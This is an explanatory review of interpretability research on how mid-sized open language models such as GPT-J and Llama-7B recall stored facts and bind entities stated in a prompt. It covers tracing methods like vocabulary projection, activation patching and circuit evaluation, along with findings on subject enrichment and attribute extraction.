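# Factual recall and entity binding in mid-sized open language models

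## Factual recall, entity binding and the methods for tracing them

Factual recall and entity binding are two ways a language model retrieves a fact. In factual recall, the model supplies a fact it learned in training. For example, it continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", though the prompt never mentions Apple. In entity binding, the prompt states the fact, and the model has to track which things go together. For example, the correct continuation of "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the" is "apple".

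Training fixes a model's weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, whereas the model computes its activations afresh for each prompt. The answer to who owns Beats Music has to come from the weights, because the prompt does not contain it. The contents of Box F were made up for this one prompt, so the weights cannot store them. Binding the apple to Box F therefore has to happen in the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* The general skill of looking things up in a prompt is still stored in the weights. Many questions need both sources. One of Feng and Steinhardt's prompts places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks for Bob's city. The model has to get Bob's link to Thailand from the prompt and recall from its weights that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok.

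The two opening prompts belong to two studies cited throughout the text below. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used statements made of a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,199 for GPT-J, so their findings cover only successful recall. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, generated prompts about seven boxes labelled with random letters, where guessing among the seven objects succeeds about 14% of the time. Their descriptions name the object before the box, while the question names the box first. If both used the same order, a model could answer without binding by finding the earlier text that matches the question and copying the next word.

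### The parts of a transformer

GPT-J, Llama-7B and most other language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in both GPT-J and Llama-7B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it:

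x at layer l = x at layer l−1 + attention output + MLP output

When the equation is applied across all the layers, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the components have added to it, so researchers can ask how much one component contributed. The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, which matter little for the argument. GPT-J differs slightly from most transformers in that its attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, whereas the MLP usually works on the stream after attention has added its output.

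Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares the query there with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head copies from, while the values determine what it copies. In the box prompt, a head at the final "the" whose query matched the key at "apple" might put a weight of 0.9 on that position, and would then copy mostly the value vector from there.

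Each token position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In "Beats Music", the token "Beats" therefore has no access to "Music", and the model can first combine the whole name at its final token. Research on recall focuses mostly on this last subject position.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the other half of each layer. It processes each position separately, expanding the vector, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back to the original size. Roughly, attention heads move information between positions, and MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts.

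After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-J, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. In the two example prompts, the last tokens are "by" and "the". The information needed for the answer must reach that position, by whatever route, before the end of the top layer.

### Why GPT-J and Llama-7B

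GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, has 6 billion parameters (individual weights) and 28 layers. Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Both are far weaker than current systems, but they became the usual subjects of this research for practical reasons.

Researchers study open models partly because all of the methods below require reading activations in the middle of a computation, and most require overwriting them, which outsiders can do only with a model whose weights they can download. The model must also be able to do the task, or there is no successful mechanism to trace. Feng and Steinhardt found their binding mechanism only in sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models, and Llama-7B answers 66% of the seven-box questions correctly. But the model can't be too large, because tracing takes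 many runs. Testing every head in Llama-7B at a single position on 300 prompts takes about 307,000 runs, and testing connections between pairs of heads takes far more. Llama-7B was also attractive because others had trained many new models from it, on conversations or arithmetic, so researchers could compare the same mechanism before and after that training.

Results from these two models may not carry over to others. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a detailed mechanism in the 12-layer GPT-2 small, then took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium. Some of the attention heads that directly affected GPT-2 medium's output did not behave like their counterparts in the small model.

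### Reading activations

Reading an activation without changing it takes less compute than any other way of looking inside a model. Vocabulary projection, which many papers call the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranking of tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the token C may enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place by the end. Applied at the last subject position, the same method could turn up words connected with Beats Music, which would suggest that the vector there carries facts about the company.

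The logit lens's word rankings only suggest what a middle layer represents. The layer may hold information in a format that the output matrix cannot decode, so a meaningless ranking does not prove that the vector is empty, and later layers may not use the words in a meaningful one. Two refinements partly address these problems. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the final answer too early and hide the steps in between. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, estimates how a change in the vector would on average alter the model's later output. This is a better indication of whether the model uses the information, but the readings are noisy in early layers, which makes it harder to study how a subject's representation first forms.

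A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. One could run Llama-7B on thousands of box prompts, save the vector at the token "F" in the question, and fit a matrix that uses this vector to predict which object the box holds. If the predictions hold up on new prompts, then information about the object is present at that position and easy to extract. This does not show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. The probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with the object. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may encode the object in a form that a linear classifier misses.

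A more powerful probe can compute the answer from other information in the vector instead of reading an answer that is already there. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement any algorithm the researcher chooses. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. One such method, amnesic probing, deletes the direction the probe found from the activation and checks whether the model does worse. A drop in performance shows that the deleted information mattered, but the absence of a drop is inconclusive because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

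### Changing activations

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite that layer's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns.

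The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts have the same language, grammar and relation, so patching between them cannot detect what handles those. If the second prompt were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, patching would locate where the model represents the language. If it were the Colosseum prompt with "country of" in place of "city of", patching would locate what selects the attribute.

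The direction of copying also affects which components researchers find. Denoising copies activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one to see what restores the answer, while noising copies from the wrong run into the right one to see what breaks it. If the answer needs both component A and component B, noising finds both, because breaking either one ruins the answer. Denoising misses both, because restoring one leaves the other wrong. If either component would suffice alone, denoising finds them and noising misses them. Denoising can also mislead researchers about where a fact is stored. A patched activation in a late layer includes the results of all the layers before it, so a restored answer shows that the needed information passes through that point, but the information may have entered the stream much earlier.

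Details of the activation patching procedure can change the conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters in which changing the output measure or the method of corrupting the prompt led to different interpretations. Some early work on recall corrupted the subject's name by adding random noise to its token vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this method is highly sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less than the early work used, the model can still recover the right answer.

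Ordinary patching alters everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only the connection between two chosen components, so head B receives the substituted output of head A while everything else receives the original. If breaking A harms the answer, path patching can distinguish whether A acts through B or acts on the output directly while B only amplifies the signal. Prakash and colleagues score each connection by the relative change in the probability of the correct token and keep the connections with the most negative scores. For example, if patching a connection lowers the probability of the correct token "apple" from 0.60 to 0.15, the score is (0.15 − 0.60)/0.60 = −0.75.

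Tracing methods identify where in a model a behaviour arises. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that localisation does not consider what the parts compute, and that a result on one dataset often fails to transfer to another. They trained a two-layer model, small enough for them to inspect each attention pattern by eye, and examined induction, the tendency to predict B after A when "A B" has occurred earlier in the text. The textbook explanation involves two cooperating heads. When they kept only the connections this explanation calls for, they recovered 28.2% of the effect, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the induction heads altogether. Adding further paths raised the figure to 48.6%.

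Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to others. The researcher sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the head converts them into weights, which makes those weights zero. To see where information about Beats Music reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues would block that position from attending to "Beats" and "Music" in a window of five neighbouring GPT-J layers, measure how far the probability of "Apple" falls, then move the window and repeat. A large fall means that information the answer depends on moves directly from the subject to the last position in those layers. The test does not identify that information, and it can miss information that travels through a position between the two.

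Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred this to replacing the output with zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the typical one. Averaging removes the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keeps what is constant. For example, if a head writes "apple" into the stream at the end of the box prompt, its average output over thousands of prompts with random objects would still indicate that some object belongs there, but not which one.

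A component may still matter even if the model's answer survives its ablation. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copied the correct name to the output. Knocking out all three reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little or no such copying began to do it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that such backups usually compensate only in part, so ablating the original component still tends to show an effect, though a smaller one than the component really has.

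### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually present the components that patching singles out as a circuit. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the connections through which one component reads another's output. A circuit is a part of this graph that is said to carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' example consists of 26 attention heads that identify the recipient in a sentence. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", these heads supply "Mary". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a more cautious working definition of a circuit, as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial share of the full model's performance on a task. By that definition a model can have several circuits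 for one task, and which of them a researcher finds depends partly on the method.

Two tests have become common. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and F for a measure of performance such as accuracy. F(C) is the performance that remains after the ablation of everything outside the circuit (often everything except the MLPs, which many studies leave in place). Faithfulness is then

F(C) / F(M)

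and a value near 1 means that the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model. Completeness compares the two again after damage. For any set K of components in the circuit, the performance of the circuit without K should stay close to that of the model without K:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

A circuit can be faithful to a model without being complete. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80% of box questions correctly and a circuit extracted from it answers 72%, so the circuit's faithfulness is 72/80 = 0.9. A group K of heads, such as those that copy the object to the last position, is then removed from both. The model still answers 70% correctly, but the circuit falls to 20%. This 50-point gap means that the model has another way of copying the object, which the circuit does not include. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a model that runs two identical circuits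 in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Each circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete.

Researchers can't check completeness on every subset of a circuit, since a circuit of 26 heads already has about 67 million, so they test a sample. The result can depend on how they choose the sample, as it did for Wang and colleagues' circuit. When they removed random groups of heads, or whole classes of heads with the same function, the circuit and the model performed similarly. But when they searched for the largest gap by adding heads to the removed set K one at a time, they found sets with a gap equal to 87% of the model's original performance. Passing the test on random subsets is therefore weak evidence of completeness.

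Faithfulness also has weaknesses, some of them because it is an average. A circuit and a model that each score 80% have a faithfulness of 1 even if they fail on different prompts. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if ablation removes heads that suppress the correct answer. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* argues more generally that the verbal definitions of these tests sound reasonable, but the formulas sometimes give counterintuitive results.

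The faithfulness score also depends on what the ablation puts in place of the missing parts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the higher score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the higher-scoring circuit agreed less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In a separate test with hand-edited circuits for comparing years, this error rate was 4.4% when the researchers ablated with activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they ablated with zeros. Their explanation is that the surviving components receive inputs unlike any they would get in the intact model, so the score partly measures how well they tolerate those inputs. However, the researchers also used ablation to measure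 agreement on new prompts, so the figures are best read as how often two reasonable scores disagree.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends heavily on how strictly a study isolates the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a task of copying repeated sequences. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every chosen component, rather than only those the search had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Prakash and colleagues describe the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B as a list of heads at token positions, and these heads keep all their connections, so the circuit's faithfulness score comes from the more lenient test.

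### What an end-to-end account would add

Faithfulness and completeness compare performance but don't show what the components do. A circuit can therefore do well on both tests without providing an end-to-end account, which is an explanation of every step from the input tokens to the output, including how the model makes each intermediate representation.

By the stricter definition, Wang and colleagues' explanation of GPT-2 small is missing steps, although they described it as end-to-end. It follows the names through the attention heads from the start of the sentence to the answer, but they left every MLP intact and reported that the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. They also said that they did not understand why one important class of heads attends where it does. Prakash and colleagues' circuit also leaves the MLPs in place, because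 they were more interested in how information moves between tokens than in how it changes along the way.

Feng and Steinhardt studied how the activations store the pairing of Bob with Thailand, and set aside the question of how the model builds those activations. To test storage alone, they replaced the activations of one country while freezing those of the people and countries after it, so that the change could not spread through the rest of the description.

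An account can also fail by missing a mechanism. In the invented case above, a researcher might explain every head in the 72% circuit and still know nothing about the other route that keeps the damaged model at 70%.

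## How a subject's name comes to carry facts about it

When GPT-J processes the name of the American football player Joe Montana, the vector at the token "Montana" begins as a fixed embedding, the same one the model would use for the US state. By layer 22 of 28, the vector's vocabulary projection ranks "football", "NFL", "quarterback", "career" and "retired" near the top. Across the early and middle layers, many facts about the subject build up in the residual stream at the subject's last token, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment.

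Some knowledge about a subject may be available before any layer has run. For example, training may have placed the embedding of "iPod" close to that of "Apple". Enrichment refers only to what the layers add.

Enrichment also differs from attribute extraction, the later step that brings the requested attribute to the position where the model predicts the answer. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" can depend only on "Beats" and "Music", so it is the same whether the next words are "is owned by" or "was founded in". This holds only when the subject comes first. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vector at "Merkel" can already reflect the relation. In cases where attention wrote the answer to the last position, Geva and colleagues found that the answer's average rank in the subject's own projection was about 1,000, out of roughly 50,000 tokens. The enriched vector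 favours the answer over most of the vocabulary but still ranks hundreds of other tokens above it.

### The attributes rate

A few impressive word lists could be hand-picked, so Geva and colleagues measured enrichment over many subjects, using prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements. Besides GPT-J, they studied GPT-2 XL, which is smaller (1.5 billion parameters) but has more layers (48). GPT-2 XL completed 1,209 prompts correctly, a number similar to GPT-J's.

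For each subject s they retrieved 100 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia and threw out those that did not contain the name exactly. They split the rest into tokens and removed duplicates, stopwords such as "the", and anything shorter than three characters. This left a set A of candidate attributes, with 1,073 tokens per subject on average for GPT-J. They then projected the vector at the last subject position onto the vocabulary and took T, the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these that appear in the candidate set:

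attributes rate = |T ∩ A| / |T|

A rate of 50% means that 25 of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia text about the subject. Random tokens from the vocabulary would score about 2%, since the candidate set contains roughly 1,073 of its 50,000 tokens.

In both models the rate at the last subject position rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It stayed much lower at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the end of the prompt. The embeddings also had lower rates. In GPT-J, the average rate was 28.6% for the best-scoring token in each name and 11.5% for the mean of the name's embeddings. The figures for GPT-2 XL were 19.3% and 4.1%. The 28.6% is a generous baseline, because each token was chosen for its score, but it suggests that a fair part of what looks like knowledge about the subject is already in GPT-J's embeddings.

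The rate's obvious weakness is that it counts words associated with a subject, whether or not they state anything true about it. If the Wikipedia paragraphs on Joe Montana mention a game against Dallas, then "Dallas" counts as an attribute, although he never played for a Dallas team. Generic words also raise the rate. GPT-J's projections include "National" for both Joe Montana and the ice hockey player Mark Messier, and "Archives" for both Messier and the iPod Classic. A word like "National" must occur in Wikipedia text on a huge number of subjects, so it should raise the rate at every position. The differences between positions are therefore better evidence than the 50% figure itself.

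### What the early layers contribute

Geva and colleagues tested which components supply the related words by zeroing the MLP outputs at the last subject position in ten consecutive layers and measuring the attributes rate at a later layer. They then did the same with attention. In GPT-2 XL, cancelling the early MLPs cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed the same trend at layer 22. Zeroing ten layers of output is a crude intervention, and part of the 88% drop could come from pushing the vector into a state that the output matrix cannot decode. But the attention test was just as crude and reduced the rate much less, so the MLPs probably supply most of the related words.

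Attention is still needed, because the MLPs cannot join the pieces of a name on their own. To study how models join such pieces, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7B normally treats as one token and compared the result with the vector for the intact word. The model reassembles "po" + "or" into "poor" well, but does badly with "err" + "or". When they copied the attention output of the second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the final representation moved 53% of the way towards "poor". For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention apparently carries information about the earlier piece to the later one, where the MLP combines the two.

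Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all twelve models they tested. The joining took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, as GPT-J does, and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Their method only works on words that also exist as a single token, which rules out most names. Nobody has used it to show that models join "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" into a representation of one athlete in the same way, though it would be odd if they had a separate procedure for names.

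How long enrichment takes depends on the test. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's vector at some layer, fed that same vector to every later layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Over 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, this was layer 4.6 on average in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 8.0 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36. For some prompts it came as late as layer 15 or 20. No single layer did the whole job. The smallest sets of layers that sufficed averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often left out layers in between. (Other sets frequently work as well, which matters for the question of where a fact is stored.)

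These numbers seem to conflict with GPT-J's attributes rate, which keeps rising long after layer 8, but the two results come from different models and measure different things. A frozen vector only has to be good enough for the rest of the network to finish the task, and some attention heads there hold facts in their own weights. The vector at layer 5 might contain the answer, or it might only identify the subject clearly enough for those heads to supply it. Most of the prompts also put the relation before the subject, so the early layers could already favour the relevant fact.

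In a harder version of the test, Hochman and colleagues gave the lower layers the activations of a different subject and supplied the finished vector only to the layers above. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen3-8B on 56%. Apparently later tokens often read the subject's position before its vector is finished, which the simple picture of enrichment followed by extraction does not include.

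### Does the vector contain facts?

Vocabulary projection works poorly on early layers, so part of the rise in the attributes rate could come from information that is present early on and only later takes a form that projection can decode. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. This is a reasonable defence of the overall rise, but it gives little evidence of when any particular fact arrives.

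Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, read the early layers by inserting a vector from one prompt at a placeholder in a second prompt that invites a description (for example "Tell me facts about X") and letting the model continue. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model described Great Britain when the vector came from the earliest layers, then the Great Depression, and Alexander only at later layers. The earliest layers may therefore be collecting associations for the wrong subject, in which case a projection that ranked "Britain" highly there would not be a mistake in the method. This technique has the opposite weakness to projection, because the layers above the insertion point can add knowledge that the vector doesn't contain. A correct description of Alexander shows that the vector identifies him, but the facts may come from those layers.

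Hochman and colleagues applied the same technique to the layers their models needed. They could recover the subject's full name at one of those layers in only 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen, although the models answered all of these prompts correctly. Either a model can retrieve a fact about a subject without first forming a representation of the subject's name, or the technique misses most such representations.

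Another difficulty is that enrichment assumes the vector at the last token represents the whole subject. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a short prompt to make models reproduce a name from that vector alone. The best models, including Pythia-6.9B, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and the best result rose to 93% when the models could copy from the original sentence. The test is strict: "New York City" counts as wrong if the text had "NYC". The models reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so they process names differently from arbitrary token sequences. How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than its length.

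Morand and colleagues treat the missing 35% as a challenge to the assumption that the last token holds the full meaning of a name. The challenge seems modest for factual recall, because a model could hold plenty of facts about a player whose name it cannot reproduce from one vector. Geva and colleagues tested the last token's role more directly. In GPT-2 XL, they let the end of the prompt attend to only one of the subject's tokens at a time, and the prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the last. Blocking attention to the last token typically lowered the probability of the answer by 50% to 100%.

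Geva and colleagues also projected the individual vectors that MLPs add to the stream in GPT-2 XL, and the results give a stronger reason to doubt that all the enriched content is factual. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one of the main contributions at layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports. For the Acura ILX, a car, a vector at layer 19 promotes "Bicycle" and "truck". These updates look more like topics (sportsperson, road vehicle) than facts about Walters or the Acura. Some of the promoted words are more specific, such as "Apple" and "iPod" for Beats Music at layer 20. It is hard to say how many are, because Geva and colleagues inspected the vectors by hand and left a count to future work.

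The model uses the content of the subject's enriched vectors, whatever that content is. When Geva and colleagues replaced these vectors with an early version in the input to later attention layers, the share of prompts in which attention produced the answer fell by up to half.

The findings above come from prompts that the model answered correctly. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They checked whether the MLP output of any layer at the last subject position ranked the true answer in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 502 tokens for GPT-J). For most correctly answered prompts, at least one layer's output did. They classed a wrong answer as an enrichment failure if no layer's output did, and as an extraction failure otherwise. Enrichment failures made up 67.3% of errors in GPT-J,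 30.2% in Pythia-6.9B and 22.1% in Llama-2-7B. This suggests that GPT-J's errors often come from missing knowledge, while Llama-2's more often come from selecting the wrong item when the knowledge is present.

The classification again depends on vocabulary projection, so a model whose MLP outputs project poorly would appear to have more enrichment failures than it does. Yu and colleagues also checked the classification causally. They added noise to the subject's embeddings until the model happened to prefer the right answer, then swapped the outputs of single components between the noisy run and the original. The lower MLPs at the subject mattered most for the enrichment errors, and the upper attention layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for the extraction errors. The distinction between the two types of error is probably real, even if the percentages are rough.

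### Other model families

GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are old models with closely related designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the knockout on 17 models, using 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts for each and windows of five layers. They also loosened the attributes rate into the objects rate, which accepts a token if a separate language model scores it as similar enough to any candidate word, with a cutoff of 0.7. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary ("combat" and "fight" pass at 0.71, "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68), but matching by similarity keeps the measure from penalising models that use different words for the same thing.

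| Early layers whose removal clearly lowered the objects rate | Models |
|---|---|
| MLPs | GPT-2 XL and most other GPT-type models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Attention | Llama-3.2-3B, most Qwen-2.5 models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Both | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
| No consistent pattern | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |

The DeepSeek models in the table are versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, and they mostly resemble the models they started from. Among the Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter one differs from both the smaller and the larger one.

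Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models concentrate factual recall in early attention rather than in the MLPs, but their other results fit a model that needs both early attention and early MLPs. In a second test they added noise to the subject's name, restored a clean vector, and then returned one component to its noisy state to measure how much of the recovery depended on it. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, doing this to the most influential MLP layer removed 83.6% of the recovery, compared with 8.3% for the most influential attention layer. They suspect that this test understates the role of attention, because information can take another route around a single blocked layer. They may be right, but the MLPs would still be important.

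It is unclear why Qwen models depend on early attention. Choe and colleagues tested two small Qwen-based models on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and early attention kept its large effect, which suggests that it does more than join the pieces of a name. MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size also did not explain why some models depend on early attention and others on early MLPs. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B has much wider MLPs than Qwen-2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 XL has narrower ones, yet both depend on early MLPs. With 100 prompts per model, some of the odder cases could be noise.

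### Models that recognise the subject too late

If enrichment happens in early layers, a model that identifies the subject only in its middle layers should have trouble recalling facts about it. Vision-language models provide a test of this. Many of them consist of an existing language model, an image encoder, and a small adapter that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model takes as input. A question can refer to "the entity shown in the image" without naming it.

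Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025, *Too Late to Recall*) asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about pictures and compared them with their text-only versions, which received the entity's name instead. To separate failures of recall from failures of recognition, they counted only questions where the model had correctly named the thing in the picture, 1,000 for each model. Eleven of the 14 did worse with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly, against 30% for its underlying Llama-2 model, and LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28%, against 44%. Two models of similar size lost little or nothing. Gemma-3-12B, which Google trained on images and text together, scored 40% both ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter model with very extensive image training, scored 28% with images and 30% with text.

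Venhoff and colleagues then estimated which layers mattered for the answer. The text-only models relied on early layers at the subject's tokens and on later layers at the end of the prompt. When the subject came from an image, Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL used both, but the three LLaVA-type models used only the later layers at the end of the prompt. Linear probes supported this. They could identify the pictured object in all layers of Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, but in the LLaVA models they did so reliably only from the middle layers on. By then the vector has passed the early MLPs, so those MLPs never receive a usable version of the subject.

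For each LLaVA-type model, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that it got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. In the most direct test, they restored the missing step by recording the text-only model's early MLP outputs at the subject's name and inserting them into the early layers of the vision model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions and 13% when they copied the vision model's own later-layer vectors back into its earlier layers.

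The 35% is probably somewhat inflated. An image has no token that corresponds to "Music" in "Beats Music", so the researchers chose where to insert the activations by estimating which position would most push the model towards the text-only model's answer, which was correct on these questions. They also reported the best of several layer ranges. The comparison with random positions uses the same MLP outputs and suggests that part of the gain comes from supplying the facts at any position. Most of the gap remained. The training that turned the language model into a vision model changed its weights. This may have made it less able to use the inserted activations, which would explain some of the remaining gap.

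An easier remedy is to have the model describe the picture before answering, which puts the subject's name into the text and gives the early layers another chance to process it. This cut the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B from 16 points to 8. The gap widened for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not improve, while its text-only version gained 5 points with the same kind of prompt.

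## How the requested attribute is read out

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to bring information about both the relation (ownership) and the subject (Beats Music) to the last position, "by". Geva and colleagues found that the relation information arrives first in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The subject information arrives in higher layers, when the vector at "Music" already encodes many words related to Beats Music. Attention heads at "by" then usually extract the answer from that vector.

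### The order of information flow

The evidence for this order comes from attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues applied separately to the subject's tokens and to the remaining tokens, which express the relation. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention in nine layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. These drops are relative, so a 60% drop would take a probability of 0.50 to 0.20.

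Some of this damage has little to do with the subject or the relation, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt hurts a GPT-style model's prediction whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks stayed in the same order, so their order is better established than the size of either effect.

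The order also held for prompts that put the relation before the subject, although blocking the relation then had an effect in more layers. In GPT-2 XL, the relation apparently arrives over several layers, since blocking its tokens in any single layer made no significant difference. A separate analysis used gradients to estimate how much each position contributes to the answer's score at each layer. It also found that the relation's tokens mattered in the first few layers and the subject's tokens mattered until about two thirds of the way up.

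### Extraction events

To find out whether what moves from the subject to the last position is the attribute itself, Geva and colleagues took the vector that each attention layer adds at the last position and applied vocabulary projection to it. They counted an extraction event at layer l whenever

top token of E · a(l) = the model's final answer

where a(l) is the attention output at the last position and E is the output matrix. For example, if the attention output of some layer at "by" ranks "Apple" above every other token, that layer extracts the attribute. They ran the same test on the MLP outputs.

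| Queries with at least one extraction event | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention layers, last position cannot attend to the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention layers, last position cannot attend to the non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention layers, last position can attend only to itself and the last subject position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
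| MLP layers, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

The attention events fell in the layers where blocking the subject hurt most, which suggests that the information moving there is the attribute. The average rank of about 1,000 mentioned earlier shows that attention was not just passing on the subject vector's top word. The MLP events overlapped heavily with the attention events, and many came after attention had already extracted the answer.

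When the subject was blocked, nearly 30% of queries still had an event. Other positions may already have picked up information about the subject ("is" and "owned" can attend to "Music"), or the relation alone may have made the answer likely.

The relation's tokens need little processing before the model can use them, while the subject's tokens need much more. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers of GPT-2 XL only the initial embeddings of the non-subject tokens, the extraction rate was 5%. With the vectors from after the first layer, it was 59%.

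### Attention heads as tables of facts

An attention head may do more than copy an attribute that the subject's vector already contains, because its weights can also link subjects to attributes. Once the head has decided where to attend, it multiplies the vector at that position by a fixed matrix W, which combines its value and output matrices, and writes the result to the last position. This makes it possible to compute, without running any prompt, what the head would write if it attended to a given token:

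score(t, u) = e(t) · W · e(u)

Here e(t) and e(u) are the embeddings of an input token t and an output token u. The scores for all pairs of tokens form a table with one row per input token. The highest entries in a row are for the words the head promotes when it attends to that token. In GPT-2 XL, a head in layer 37 has "Apple" among the top entries in the row for "iPod". A head in layer 33 has "pitcher" among the top entries in the row for "ito", the end of the name of the baseball player Barry Zito.

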